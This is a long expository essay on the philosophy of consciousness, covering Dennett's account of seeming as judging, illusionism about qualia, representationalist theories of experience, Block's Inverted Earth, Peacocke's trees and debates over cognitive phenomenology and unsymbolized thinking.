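"Judging" is also an odd word for what Dennett has in mind. He starts from a caricature of someone sitting in the dark to whom it suddenly occurs that there is something pink out there, much as it might occur to you that somebody is standing behind you. He then removes the person, which leaves many separate events that he calls "content-fixations". In each of them, some part of the brain settles something about the scene, such as that a region is pink, and nobody has to be able to express the result in a "that" clause. Dennett's theory is therefore not quite the belief theory of Armstrong and Pitcher, and the Müller-Lyer lines are a weaker objection to it.

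### A spot that changes colour

Dennett also argues that real seeming would sometimes be a fact that nothing could reveal. His main evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau (1976), who showed people two small spots of different colours, one after the other, in slightly different places. Each spot was lit for 150 milliseconds, with a gap of 50 milliseconds between them. When two such spots are the same colour, people see a single spot moving, an illusion called the phi phenomenon. Nelson Goodman had asked Kolers what would happen if the colours differed. When the first spot is red and the second green, people see one spot that starts moving towards the second position and abruptly turns green about halfway there, at a place they could mark with a pointer.

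The spot seems to turn green before it reaches the place where the green light comes on. People see the change on their first trial, and still see it when the experimenters vary the second spot's colour and direction at random, so the brain isn't relying on past trials. It must add the movement and the change of colour after it has detected the green spot.

Dennett and Kinsbourne, in a 1992 paper, describe two accounts of what happens next. On the first, which they call "Stalinesque", the brain alters the experience before it occurs. It holds back the red spot until the green one arrives and inserts the movement between them. The person then experiences the whole sequence and later remembers it correctly. The name refers to Stalin's show trials, in which a false story was acted out in public. On the second account, she experiences a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one, but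 before she can say anything, a false memory of a moving spot replaces her memory of both. They call this account "Orwellian", after the ministry in *1984* that rewrites history.

A simple test seems to favour the Orwellian account. Suppose we ask her to press a button as soon as she experiences a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect her to press it just as quickly whether or not a green spot follows. Signals take time to travel from eye to brain and from brain to hand, and the rest of her response time is too short to include a delay of 200 milliseconds. So she was apparently conscious of the red spot before the green one appeared. But a defender of the Stalinesque account can reply that she pressed the button before she was conscious of anything red.

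She can't settle the matter by paying closer attention, because the experience would seem the same to her on both accounts. A complete record of her brain activity wouldn't help either. It would show when each part of her brain detected red or green and when the false movement was added, but both sides could accept all of this and still disagree about whether the addition came before or after the moment of experience. The same dispute could arise over whether the people who denied noticing a red line had never experienced it or had immediately forgotten it.

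Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is no fact about which account is true. That nobody could find out would be a poor reason by itself, since nobody can find out about the leaves on the oak in 1500 either. But they also argue that an exact moment of experience would require a place in the brain where everything comes together, so that we could ask what arrived there first. They call this imaginary place the "Cartesian Theater". The brain has no such place. Different regions detect colour, shape and movement at different times, and no single region collects all the results.

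This is a strong argument against an exact moment of experience, but it doesn't show that there is no experience, since a storm can also be real without an exact first moment. Carman (2007), in *Dennett on seeming*, accepts that sensory appearances are indeterminate on a very small scale but denies that this is any reason to reduce seeming to judging.

A defender of real seeming can also use a point of Dennett's. Someone who hears "Tom arrived at the party after Bill did" learns about Tom first, but learns that Bill arrived first. The order in which we represent events can differ from the order in which we represent them as happening. So an experience that begins after the green flash might present the spot as having moved before the flash. On this account, the brain need not delay the experience of the red spot, and the viewer need not have a false memory of her experience. Dennett would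 say that once the brain has represented the movement, it doesn't need to display it as well. That seems right, but it leaves open whether representing the movement in this way is judging that it happened or experiencing it.

### What a belief is about and what causes it

By 2020 Dennett thought that people believe in qualia because they confuse what a belief is about with what causes it. The two are often the same, as when a red stripe on a flag causes someone to believe that the flag has a red stripe. But a child's belief in Santa Claus is about a man with a sleigh, and her parents cause it. Dennett likened qualia to Santa Claus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

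An afterimage shows how the mistake might arise. In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, Dennett (2015) describes a woman who stares at an American flag printed in the opposite colours and then looks at a white wall, where a red, white and blue flag seems to appear. She picks out one of its red stripes. She is inclined to believe something about a red stripe, but there isn't one. The wall is white, and nothing in her eyes or brain is both red and striped. The stripe seems to be there because her eyes have adapted to the printed colours, so white light now produces some of the nerve activity that a red stripe normally would, though the activity itself isn't red.

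She may still feel that something must be red, and since it isn't on the wall, she may decide that it is in her mind. *Dennett and the Reality of Red* quotes a passage in which Dennett describes this move as positing a private, inner cause with the same properties as the public things that usually cause such beliefs. He compares it with insisting that something ghost-shaped must come between Scrooge's supper and his belief in Marley's ghost, when a blot of mustard may have caused the belief, as Scrooge himself suggests. Dennett also imagines a drone that avoids shooting at ambulances by detecting red crosses. Its computer works on strings of digits, and installing a screen inside for it to watch would not improve it.

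The diagnosis works well against Jackson's argument for sense-data, which assumed that whenever something looks red to a person, she is aware of something that is red. In *The Grand Illusion*, a review of a later book by Dennett, Tye (2018) agrees that no red stripe exists. There is only a representation of one, and a representation of something red need not be red, just as the eagle that represents the United States need not be large.

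But many defenders of qualia think only that the woman's experience shares a property with other people's experiences of red stripes. They never thought that anything in her was red and striped. The shared property need not resemble the red of cloth or paint, so they are not looking for a red cause to match a belief about something red. Dennett answers that they still have the order of events backwards. They think that qualia cause our judgements about how things look, but he thinks that if there were any qualia, they would be *effects* of those judgements.

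Dennett illustrates this with a test that Ned Block once took to find out which side of his brain dealt mainly with language. Words and nonsense words flashed up on the left or right of a screen, and Block had to say which they were. He did worse on the left, and remarked that the words there looked blurry. Dennett asked whether he had found them difficult because they were blurry, or they had seemed blurry because he found them difficult. Block admitted that he couldn't tell by introspection. Dennett thinks the difficulty came first, since there was presumably nothing wrong with the left half of the lens in each of Block's eyes. He is probably right, but the words still looked blurry to Block, and that blurry look could be a quale even if it was an effect of how his brain processed the words.

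To answer a defender who accepts all this, Dennett has to apply his distinction again, this time to the woman's belief that her experience has a certain felt quality. Perhaps, as illusionists think, this belief too is about something that doesn't exist, and its cause is a brain state that has no such quality.

### What "seems" means to an illusionist

Dennett, in *Instead of Qualia*, denies that there are any qualia but adds, "I agree wholeheartedly that there seem to be." A weak illusionist, who rejects only qualia in the strict senses, can easily make sense of this. On this view, a person has an experience with phenomenal character and wrongly takes that character to be, for example, private or simple.

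A strong illusionist, who denies that phenomenal character exists, has to be more careful with "seem". If experiences seemed to have qualities in the way that the evening sky seems red to the walker, this seeming would itself have phenomenal character, which she denies. She therefore needs a sense of "seem" that involves no phenomenal character, and for that she needs something like Dennett's claim about real seeming.

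Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, begins by explaining what it is for something to look yellow. Most of what reaches the senses has little effect, but some of it sets off reactions throughout the brain and body, in the systems for belief, memory, emotion and speech, and in heartbeat and breathing. Dennett called this "fame in the brain", and Frankish holds that an experience is just the sum of these reactions. After someone has stared at a patch of purplish blue, a white wall sets off the reactions that a yellow one normally would. She may know that the wall is white, but she can't switch the reactions off, and her visual system keeps signalling yellow. When she says that the wall *seems* yellow, she is reporting these reactions.

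The second step explains why she believes in a yellow quale. Her brain keeps track of its own reactions, because it is useful to recognize them, compare them and tell other people about them. This requires only a rough summary, which leaves out nearly all the detail, so a complicated pattern of reactions strikes her as a simple quality that she can't put into words. This "striking her" is also a set of reactions, including a firm belief that she is directly aware of such a quality.

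The two levels in Frankish's account of the wall also help with a puzzle about Otto. *Appearance and Reality* (2014), a blog post, points out that if "it seems to be so" just means "I believe that it is so", then "it seems to be so, but it isn't" means "I believe that it is so, but it isn't", which makes no sense. Yet people often say the first sentence about afterimages. On Frankish's account, they aren't contradicting themselves, because their visual system registers yellow while they believe, on reflection, that the wall is white.

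But this solution changes the meaning of Dennett's claim by using "judge" in a sense in which a person need not believe what her visual system judges. Dennett does use the word that way, deliberately applying it to the drone's detection of a red cross. In this thin sense, the sky's looking red to the walker may well be a kind of judging. It could still differ in all the usual ways from her belief that the sky is red. For example, it need not involve her concept of the sky, and it would not disappear if she learned that her glasses were tinted. The contrast between an experience and an ordinary belief therefore remains. Dennett questions whether an appearance involves anything more than detecting things and reacting to them.

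Frankish also offers an explanation of why we trust people's reports of how things seem to them. He imagines a fire alarm that plays a recording of someone shouting, "The fire alarm is going off!" The recording can't be wrong, because playing it is what the alarm does when it goes off. Similarly, being disposed to say that something seems yellow is one of the reactions that make up its seeming yellow, but it is only one of them. If that disposition occurred without any of the others, the report would be like a recording that came on by itself in a silent building, and it isn't clear that anything would seem yellow to the speaker.

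### An apparent headache

Pain seems to be the hardest case for an illusionist, because anyone to whom it seems that she has a headache has one, whereas two lines can look unequal when they are equal. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) credits David Chalmers with a version of the objection on which being under the impression that one is in pain is already an experience, so the illusion requires what the illusionist denies. Tye argues more generally that an illusion occurs when something appears other than it is, and that whenever something appears some way to someone, there is something it is like for her. Without consciousness, then, nothing could appear to anybody, and there could be no illusions.

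Frankish replies that this assumes the view of illusions that he rejects. If the woman really were aware of a painful quale, it would make her groan, look for aspirin, want the pain to stop and be certain that something hurt. In Frankish's view, being under the illusion of having a painful quale consists of undergoing all these effects without the quale. He can even agree that an apparent headache is a real headache, since he thinks a headache is a pattern of such reactions. He also sees no need to stop talking about what pains are like. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an online exchange, he says that such talk indicates the psychological impact that things are having on us.

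This clears him of contradicting himself, but what he asks us to imagine is very like a zombie. Dennett once wrote, "We're all zombies", though he added in a footnote that it would be dishonest to quote this out of context. Galen Strawson quoted both the line and the footnote in an exchange with him in The New York Review of Books. The context makes the line less shocking, since Dennett thinks nobody has the extra properties that zombies are supposed to lack. But a woman with a headache may feel sure that she has something a zombie would lack, namely the feeling of pain. Tye says that nothing is more certain to him than that he experiences pains and itches, and that no argument could convince him otherwise.

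In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer observes that most people readily accept that a straight stick only looks bent in water, but find it almost impossible to believe that their pains have no felt quality. He thinks illusionists must explain why their view is so much harder to believe than other claims about illusions. He has suggested that we naturally think of a false appearance as an experience just like the one we would have if the appearance were true. On that way of thinking, an illusion of pain would have to feel like pain, so a painless illusion of pain seems absurd to us.

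If this is correct, we would find illusionism absurd even if it were true, so our finding it absurd is weaker evidence against it than Tye supposes. But a psychological explanation of our belief in qualia is not evidence for illusionism, since true beliefs have such explanations too, presumably including people's belief that they have feet. Frankish therefore needs independent reasons to doubt that there are qualia. In one of several he offers, you look along a shelf in the fridge and don't see a jar of pickles, then look again and find it in plain view. If your inner display included the jar the first time, it is hard to see how you missed it. If it didn't, there would have been a blank space on the shelf, which you would have noticed. This is a good objection to the view that we have an inner display about which we are never wrong. Someone who allows that we make mistakes about our experience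 could reply that the shelf looked vaguely crowded, and that you had no accurate idea of how it looked.

Frankish's other main reasons have a similar limitation. He asks how a physical brain could detect non-physical qualities, and why it would create them if it had to convert them back into nerve signals before it could act on them. These are hard questions for a dualist. Tye, however, suggests that seeming to see a red stripe is a real state of mind, which represents a stripe and is conscious because of its role in a "global workspace", where information becomes available to the rest of the mind. This is very close to Frankish's fame in the brain. Tye concludes that there is something it is like to see the stripe, while Frankish says that consciousness is real but not what it seems. Their disagreement is now partly about whether fame in the brain should be called "phenomenal character".

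### Judging when nothing appears

The walker's blind neighbour judges that the sky is red, but it doesn't look red to her. So there must be more to looking red than being judged red, and Carman calls Dennett's reduction of seeming to judging implausible.

Dennett accepts the facts behind this objection. He says recalling that a flag is red, white and blue certainly differs from picturing it in colour. He also describes a stormy night when one flash of lightning shows him on your left and another, two seconds later, on your right. You infer that he has moved, and you can tell that you haven't *seen* him move. With the coloured spots, you do seem to see the movement. He explains the difference by saying that seeing involves much more judging, of a different kind. When the walker looks up, her visual system registers the shade, brightness and position of every part of the sky, and each result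 affects the rest of her brain, whereas her neighbour only hears one sentence. Dennett could add that even a patch-by-patch description of the clouds would not set off the same activity in the neighbour's visual system.

Dennett adds that colours set off feelings and expectations that we rarely notice. In one of his stories, a Mr Clapgras wakes up with all his emotional reactions to colours reversed. He can still name and sort colours perfectly, but food looks so disgusting that he has to eat blindfolded. He notices that something is wrong, so he must have been expecting his old reactions. Dennett takes this to show that seeing a colour is less simple than it seems, and that we can explain Clapgras's distress without supposing that he has lost any intrinsic quality.

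The Clapgras story suggests that our reactions are part of how colours seem to us. But Clapgras's opinions about which things are yellow haven't changed, so if his experience of the egg has changed, it can't consist in those opinions. Dennett has to count Clapgras's failure to smile, and his surprise at not smiling, as part of how the egg seems to him. Dennett is entitled to do so, but then "judging" is a rather misleading name for what seeming consists in.

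### Babies and dogs

A baby with colic presumably feels pain, but it is hard to believe that she also judges that she feels pain. Dogs raise the same problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye writes that dogs can hallucinate but can't judge whether hallucinating a bone is like or unlike seeing a squirrel. He is criticizing a theory that defines hallucinations partly by what their subjects can tell apart, but his example counts equally against any theory on which having an experience requires a judgement about it.

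Frankish wrote that when we have a conscious experience, we either notice that we are having it or could easily do so. Kastrup (2020), in *No ghost, just a shell*, replies that Frankish has confused raw experience with the further awareness that one is having an experience, and that a creature might have the experience without that awareness.

The objection is correct, but it affects Dennett and Frankish less than Kastrup thinks. The judgements that Dennett identifies with seeming are about bones and pink rings, and they require neither language nor a concept of experience. Frankish, at least in his 2025 account, uses introspection mainly to explain why people believe in qualia. On his view, a dog that smells a bone and reacts with its whole brain and body is conscious, even if it has never had an illusion about its own mind.

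Language without the right behaviour may not be enough either. In his 2025 revision of the encyclopedia entry, Tye rejects the argument that language models are already conscious because they can talk about trading off pain against other things. He says that talking about a trade-off is different from making one, as a hungry person does by holding on to a very hot plate to get the food.

The baby is still a problem for strong illusionism. If painful qualities are an illusion that comes from introspection, and the baby doesn't introspect, her colic doesn't even *seem* to her to have such a quality. The state itself, with its distress and its urge to get away, must then be what is bad for her, however little she knows about it. Frankish has acknowledged the worry that illusionists deny what gives consciousness its ethical value. He says it should give them pause, though a view with troubling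 ethical implications might still be true. He can insist that distress is bad whether or not it has any further quality. But "distress" usually means something felt, and a realist will say that he relies on this meaning to make his answer sound right. To answer this objection, he would have to explain what is bad about the baby's reactions in words that don't already imply that she feels them.

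## Experiences that represent and thoughts that are felt

A baby with colic may be too young to judge anything, but her pain might still represent something as being wrong with her stomach. If so, the pain has representational content. It would then be a mistake to divide the mind into states that have a feel but no content, such as pains, and states that have content but no feel, such as beliefs. Representationalists hold that every felt state has content, and that its feel consists in having content of a certain kind. Other philosophers reject the division because they think conscious thoughts have a feel of their own.

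### The red patch on the wall

Harman (1990), in *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience*, describes a woman, Eloise, looking at a painting of a unicorn. She can attend to the unicorn, or to the pattern of paint that makes the canvas a picture of one. Then she looks at a tree. If her experience were an inner picture, she should likewise be able to shift her attention from the tree to whatever in her experience represents it. Harman calls this supposed feature "mental paint" and denies that she is aware of any. The colours she finds all seem to belong to the tree and its surroundings. He invites readers to try this with a tree themselves, and predicts that they will find only features of the tree, including its position relative to them.

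In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye gives the example of a round patch of red paint on a white wall. You attend to its colour and shape, and then try to attend to your experience of the patch instead. According to philosophers who accept the argument, you find no new qualities that belong to the experience, only the same red and roundness, which still seem to be on the wall. Philosophers call this the *transparency* of experience, because attention seems to pass through the experience to the things it presents.

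Lycan holds that even when you hallucinate a tomato, the red you seem to see is a property that your experience represents a tomato as having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) gives an example that supports this view. You are looking at a ripe tomato when you hallucinate another one just like it to the right. The two look exactly alike, so the red you seem to see on the right is presumably the same property as the red on the left, which belongs to a real tomato.

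The transparency argument makes it very plausible that visual experiences represent things outside the mind, but few opponents of representationalism deny this. To show that the feel of an experience involves nothing else, the representationalist must add that any further feature would be open to introspection, and that introspection never reveals one. Ned Block accepts that introspection doesn't show us intrinsic features of experience *as* intrinsic, but he thinks we might still be aware of them, just as a guest at a party can see a spy without seeing that he is a spy. If what it is like to see blue consists in some intrinsic feature of the experience, anyone who knows what it is like is aware of that feature, whatever she takes it to be. On this view, attending more closely to what we see won't settle whether experiences have such features.

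Block also points out that we can notice when our vision is blurred. When a short-sighted woman takes off her glasses and looks at a tree, the blur seems to belong to her seeing rather than to the tree, so it looks like a feature of the experience that she can introspect. Tye answers that a blurred experience has less content. Someone with good eyesight who looks at a blurry painting sees exactly where its soft edges lie. The woman without her glasses sees a tree with sharp edges, but her experience leaves open, within limits, where those edges are. This explains why poor eyesight and soft edges look different to us. It is less clear that missing information alone explains how a blurred edge looks.

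### Content without concepts

Many things represent red without anything looking red to anyone. The word "rouge" on a blackboard does, and so does the belief of the walker's blind neighbour when people in the street tell her the evening sky is red. A representationalist therefore has to say what is special about the way experiences represent. Lycan appeals to the role a state plays in the visual system or another sensory system. Tye requires that the content be "poised", meaning ready to influence what the person believes and wants, and that it be *nonconceptual*.

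A state has nonconceptual content if someone can be in it without having the concepts needed to say what it represents. Tye imagines several people looking at a telescope from the same angle. One recognizes it, another doesn't, and a third is a small child. Only the first is in a position to believe that there is a telescope in front of her, but it probably looks much the same to all of them. Their experiences all represent the same surfaces, edges, colours and shapes. Tye compares this shared content to a stage in David Marr's theory of vision (1982) when the visual system has computed how the visible surfaces are arranged but has not yet identified any objects.

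The content of experience also seems to be more fine-grained than the content of most beliefs. The belief that a rose is red would be true if the rose were any of many shades of red, but someone looking at it sees just one of them, such as Tye's red-17. John McDowell rejects nonconceptual content, and philosophers who agree with him can say that a temporary concept such as "that shade" is as exact as any experience.

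Adam Pautz points out another difference between experience and belief. A muddled person can believe that a surface is round and also believe that it is square, but no surface can look both round and square to her. Nor can anything look pure red and pure yellow in the same place at the same time. Pautz thinks that such appearances are strictly impossible, and he asks why experience should have these limits if it is a form of representation, as belief is. Jeff Speaks replies that the limits may come only from how our senses happen to work, and that creatures with different senses might not have them. That would answer Pautz's challenge, but human experiences would still differ from human beliefs in this respect.

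For a representationalist, experience and belief are two kinds of representation. When the walker sees the red sky and believes that it is red, both states represent the sky as red, and both are inaccurate if it only looks red through her tinted glasses. Her experience is visual and specifies an exact shade, and a baby could have one like it, whereas her belief requires concepts and can outlast the sunset. On this view, both states have content, and the experience is felt because of the way it represents the sky.

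An experience is even easier to distinguish from a belief about that experience. The walker's experience represents the sky, whereas her belief that she is seeing red represents her own state of mind. Representationalists often mention a driver on a familiar road who stops at a red light while thinking about something else. He must have seen the red, but he did not realize at the time that he was seeing it. On their view, a colour can be present in someone's experience even if she is unaware of it, so having an experience does not require a belief about that experience.

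### A planet with a yellow sky

If the feel of an experience consists in its content, neither could change while the other stayed the same. Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, argues that content could change while the feel remained. His story, with the walker as its heroine, goes like this:

1. On a planet called Inverted Earth, everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart here. The midday sky is yellow and grass is red. When the evening sky would be red here, it is green there. The inhabitants' colour words are also switched, so they call that evening sky "red".
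2. Scientists drug the walker, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes, change the colour of her skin and hair, and leave her on Inverted Earth in place of her double.
3. She wakes up and notices nothing unusual. The evening sky is green, but the lenses cancel the difference, so it looks to her just as red skies always have. When she says that it is red, her new neighbours agree.
4. At first she is mistaken, because by "red" she means the colour of ripe tomatoes on Earth. After many years, her words and beliefs come to concern the same colours as her neighbours' do, so when she calls the sky "red" she correctly describes it as green. Block holds that the content of her visual experience changes too, since green things now normally cause the state she is in when she looks at such a sky.
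5. What it is like for her to look at the evening sky has stayed the same throughout.

If all this is possible, her experience feels the same even though it once represented red and now represents green, so how it feels cannot be its content. Block thinks this argument is better than the one from the inverted spectrum, which usually involves comparing two people's experiences. Here there is only one person, and her experience seems to her never to have changed.

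Bartlett explains in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* that the story threatens *externalist* views, on which the content of colour experience depends on a person's normal environment. Other representationalists, such as David Chalmers, think that colour experiences also have a kind of content that depends only on what is inside the person. They can say that the walker's experience keeps this content when she moves, because nothing inside her has changed except the lenses. They then have to explain what this content is, since it can't simply be that the sky is red or that it is green.

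The simplest externalist reply, in Tye's view, appeals to evolution. The walker's ancestors evolved on Earth, where the state she is in had the function of registering red. It would keep that function however long she lived elsewhere, much as a smoke alarm is still a smoke alarm even if flour dust sets it off every morning. If so, the content of her experience never changes. But the reply implies that she misperceives the colour of everything for the rest of her life, even after her beliefs about colours have become true. It also faces a problem with Donald Davidson's imaginary Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a living person, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no ancestors, so none of his states has a function that evolution gave it. On this theory he could not feel pain, which many philosophers find very hard to believe.

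Fred Dretske and Lycan have defended a bolder reply, that the feel of her experience depends on her surroundings too. If her experience comes to represent green, it also comes to have the quality that experiences of green have. If the content of her memories has changed as well, she now remembers the skies of her youth as green, so she would find no difference when she compared past and present. This view is consistent, and Dennett's patient with the altered memory links was in a similar position. But it means that the way the sky looks to her could change completely just because she had lived somewhere long enough, with no change in her brain to account for it.

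Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, argues that externalists can overcome the difficulties they face whether they say that the lenses would eventually change the content of the walker's experience or that they would not. Papineau, in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, agrees with Block about the feel. But while Block thinks that an experience has both mental paint and features that relate it to the world, Papineau thinks that a conscious sensory experience has only qualitative aspects and no essential relation to anything beyond the person. On his view, the walker's experience stays the same because she stays the same.

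Inverted Earth therefore challenges the view that content depends on the environment and that feel is nothing but content. A representationalist can avoid Block's conclusion by giving up the first claim, or by keeping both and accepting one of the strange results.

### Two trees beside a road

In Christopher Peacocke's best-known example, from *Sense and Content* (1983), you are standing on a straight road with two trees beside it, one a hundred yards away and the other two hundred. The trees look the same height to you, and they are. But the nearer tree also, in a sense, takes up more of your visual field. An accurate experience can't represent one tree as both larger than the other and the same size. So the nearer tree's greater share of the visual field seems to be a feature of your experience that is not part of its representational content.

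Millar (2010), in *Peacocke's trees*, complains that people often misread this example as a case in which two experiences have the same content but feel different. Peacocke was making the weaker claim that at least one felt feature of experience is not identical with anything the experience represents. Millar calls this feature "phenomenal size". It can't be the representation of physical height, since both trees look the same height, or of distance, since a tall tree and a short one at the same distance also differ in phenomenal size.

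Tye identifies it with the representation of visual angle, which is the angle between a line from the eye to the top of the tree and a line from the eye to the bottom. For a tree of height *h* at distance *d*, the angle is roughly

2 arctan(*h*/2*d*).

If both trees are ten yards tall, the nearer one takes up about 5.7 degrees of your visual field and the farther one about 2.9. Your experience can then represent the trees as equal in height and unequal in angle without contradiction. Peacocke rejected this idea because few people have the concept of a visual angle. Tye replies that they don't need the concept, since the content is nonconceptual and requires only that something in the visual system vary reliably with the angle.

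Millar objects that people have two eyes, and a cup held close to the left eye fills a wider angle for that eye than for the right, yet you see one cup with one phenomenal size. We might use the angle from a point midway between the eyes, but a thing can have the same phenomenal size when you close one eye, so Millar doubts that any relation to both eyes will do. This matters little for a tree a hundred yards away, where the angles at the two eyes are practically equal. His footnote about the moon is more troubling for Tye. The moon looks much bigger near the horizon than overhead, though its visual angle hardly changes. Tye could treat this as an illusion about visual angle, but Millar suspects that whatever enlarges the moon also affects how we see ordinary things.

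According to Lycan, your experience represents two trees of equal size by representing two coloured shapes of unequal size. Millar replies that the shapes would be there only if you were facing something like a huge stage set of painted cut-outs, and then there would be no trees where you seem to see them. On Lycan's account, then, the experience as a whole could never be accurate, which is odd for an ordinary view down a road.

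Susanna Schellenberg's proposal seems more promising. How a tree presents itself from a certain place is a fact about the tree and the place, just as real as the tree's height, and you may see the height partly by seeing this property. The proposal fits Harman's remark that we can attend to relations between the tree and ourselves. Someone still has to say exactly which property phenomenal size corresponds to. Peacocke's example shows that the answer isn't obvious, but not that there is none.

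### Moods

It is harder to say what a mood could represent. A man may wake up depressed for no reason he knows of, and a drug may later make him elated. These states feel different, but neither seems to be about anything. Georges Rey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of representational theories, writes that states such as elation and anxiety "seem to be just overall states of oneself".

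A representationalist could limit the theory to perception, but then the feel of moods would need some other explanation, and that explanation might also account for the feel of perception. Tye and Lycan argue instead that moods have content. Elation may represent one's surroundings as beautiful and exciting, and anxiety with no particular object may represent that something bad is about to happen. The view has some support in the fact that elated people often say everything looks wonderful.

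But an anxious woman and a calm one who has just read a gloomy forecast might both represent that something bad is about to happen, and only the anxious woman has a knot in her stomach. The representationalist can answer, as with the blind neighbour, that only she represents it in the felt way. She may even know that nothing is wrong and still feel anxious, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. However, the supposed content seems to be a small part of what her anxiety is like. Lycan concedes this for some states. He thinks that the awfulness of a pain, as opposed to its throbbing, comes from the sufferer's wish for it to stop and the way it distracts her. If much of a mood's feel comes from such effects, we can explain moods without mental paint, but content alone can't explain how they feel.

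### The news in French

Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagines two men listening to the news in French. Jacques speaks only French and Jack speaks only English. The same sounds reach both men, but Strawson thinks their experiences are plainly different, because only Jacques has the experience of understanding what the newsreader says. Strawson calls thought "an experiential modality to be reckoned alongside the other experiential modalities", in a passage that Tye quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

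The two men may also hear the broadcast differently. To someone who knows no French, it can sound like an unbroken stream, while a French speaker hears separate words. Strawson has another example that largely avoids this difficulty. The English sentence "Empedocles leaped" sounds just like the German "Empedocles liebt" ("Empedocles loves"), but understanding one is quite different from understanding the other.

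Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002) give an example with a single listener, who hears the sentence "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs." Most people at first hear only a repeated word. Then they realize that "dog" can be a verb meaning "to follow", and that the sentence means that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. When they hear it again, the sounds are the same but the experience seems to have changed. Horgan and Tienson also think that different attitudes to the same proposition feel different. For example, wondering whether rabbits have tails does not feel like thinking that they do.

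Tye answers that these examples leave out much of what the listeners feel. When we read or think, we often seem to hear an inner voice, with stress and intonation. We may also picture things, and feel bored or uneasy. Tye thinks that nothing felt remains once we take away the inner voice, the images, the emotions and the sensations of reading. Someone who has understood the sentence about dogs will probably hear a slight break after the third word, and may feel pleased with herself. Jacques may be alarmed by the news while Jack is merely bored. A listener who knows that Empedocles is supposed to have jumped into a volcano may picture that on hearing the English sentence and something different on hearing the German.

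These answers are plausible for each example, but it is hard to check whether they are complete. Strawson and Tye both imagine removing the sensory parts, but they disagree about what is left. The philosophers who voted on this question at the 2002 seminar were also divided. Susanna Siegel and Tim Bayne take a middle position, that hearing itself can represent meanings as well as pitch and loudness. If so, Jacques's understanding changes what he experiences by changing his hearing, and thought does not need to be a further sense.

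David Pitt (2004) bases his argument on how we know our own thoughts, so it doesn't depend on imagining anything away. When the walker thinks that a red evening sky means a fine morning, she normally knows that she is thinking, and not hearing or tasting something. She also knows that she is thinking this and not, say, that she left the oven on. She doesn't work this out from her behaviour. Pitt argues that she could know it so directly only if each kind of thought had its own phenomenal character, by which she could recognize the thought, much as she can tell an itch from an ache.

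She might instead know what she is thinking because her mind copies the content of the thought into her judgement about it. The judgement "I am thinking that a red sky means a fine morning" contains the very proposition she was thinking, and her mind may have copied it without recognizing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey lists this kind of copying among the ways we might be aware of the contents of our own minds. Pitt could object that copying would give her a correct belief about her thought without making the thought conscious. But his argument started from the fact that she knows what she is thinking, and copying would explain that without a special feel.

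### Thinking without words

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades collecting evidence that much conscious thinking comes without words or pictures. If all of it came with them, it would be very difficult to tell whether the thinking had a feel of its own. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, people carry a device that beeps at random during their day, usually about six times. At each beep they write down what was in their experience just before it, and an interviewer questions them about their notes within 24 hours.

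In a typical example from Hurlburt and Akhter's *Unsymbolized thinking* (2008), a woman they call Abigail was wondering, when a beeper sounded, whether her friend Julio would be driving his car or his pickup truck that afternoon. The thought was definite, but she reported no words and no image of Julio or either vehicle. Hurlburt and Akhter call this *unsymbolized thinking* and distinguish it from a hunch or a vague feeling.

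To measure how common unsymbolized thinking is, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) gave a questionnaire on psychological distress to large introductory psychology classes and randomly selected 30 students across the whole range of scores. Unsymbolized thinking occurred in 22 per cent of the sampled moments. Individual students ranged from 0 to 80 per cent, and 8 of the 30 never reported it. Inner speech was hardly more common, and *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* gives its frequency as 26 per cent of samples, with a range from 0 to 75 per cent. That frequency is much lower than in an earlier study mentioned in *Inner Speech*, in which college students filled in a short questionnaire after each beep and reported an inner monologue about three quarters of the time.

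Unsymbolized thinking would be a serious problem for Tye if it is as Hurlburt and Akhter describe it. They say that it appears directly in experience, and that people can tell it from emotions and bodily sensations. Something would then be left after we took away all the words, images and emotions. But it would not directly support Strawson or Pitt. Hurlburt and Akhter insist that it isn't the experience of understanding a sentence, because it occurs with no sentence to understand.

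Tye accepts that some thoughts occur without images or sensations, such as those involved in recognizing everyday things by sight. He could say the same about Abigail's thought and deny that it felt like anything. She knew what she was wondering, and in one sense that makes the thought conscious. But her report that she was wondering does not show whether there was something it was like for her to wonder it.

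Peter Carruthers even doubts that the thoughts were conscious. His example is a woman called Diane, who was looking at a box of breakfast cereal when the beeper sounded. She reported wondering, without words, whether to buy it, and thinking that it might go to waste because she didn't usually eat breakfast. Carruthers points out that anyone who knew her habits could have guessed this. He thinks she quickly and unknowingly worked out what she must have been thinking and mistook the result for something she had observed.

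Hurlburt and Akhter reply that we would expect people who are guessing to choose a more ordinary answer. Many participants believe that thinking without words is impossible, and are embarrassed to report doing it. A woman called Evelyn was watching an advertisement for an internet provider and wondering whether it was cheaper than hers. When the interviewer asked whether the thought had come in words or pictures, she looked helpless but kept saying that she was "just thinking". This is good evidence that she wasn't trying to give a conventional answer. She put the thought into slightly different words each time she described it, which Hurlburt and Akhter take as a sign that the original thought had no words. But we might expect the same from someone reconstructing what she had been thinking.

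The dispute is over a century old. Psychologists at Würzburg reported thoughts without images, while those in E. B. Titchener's laboratory at Cornell maintained that careful observers could always find at least a faint one. In 1993, Hurlburt and a colleague reviewed the old reports and concluded that participants in both laboratories had mostly described the same thing, but their professors had interpreted it differently. Hurlburt and Akhter admit that an extremely faint image may be impossible to distinguish from no image. Their evidence against Tye is therefore limited, since a faint image could account for a faint feel.

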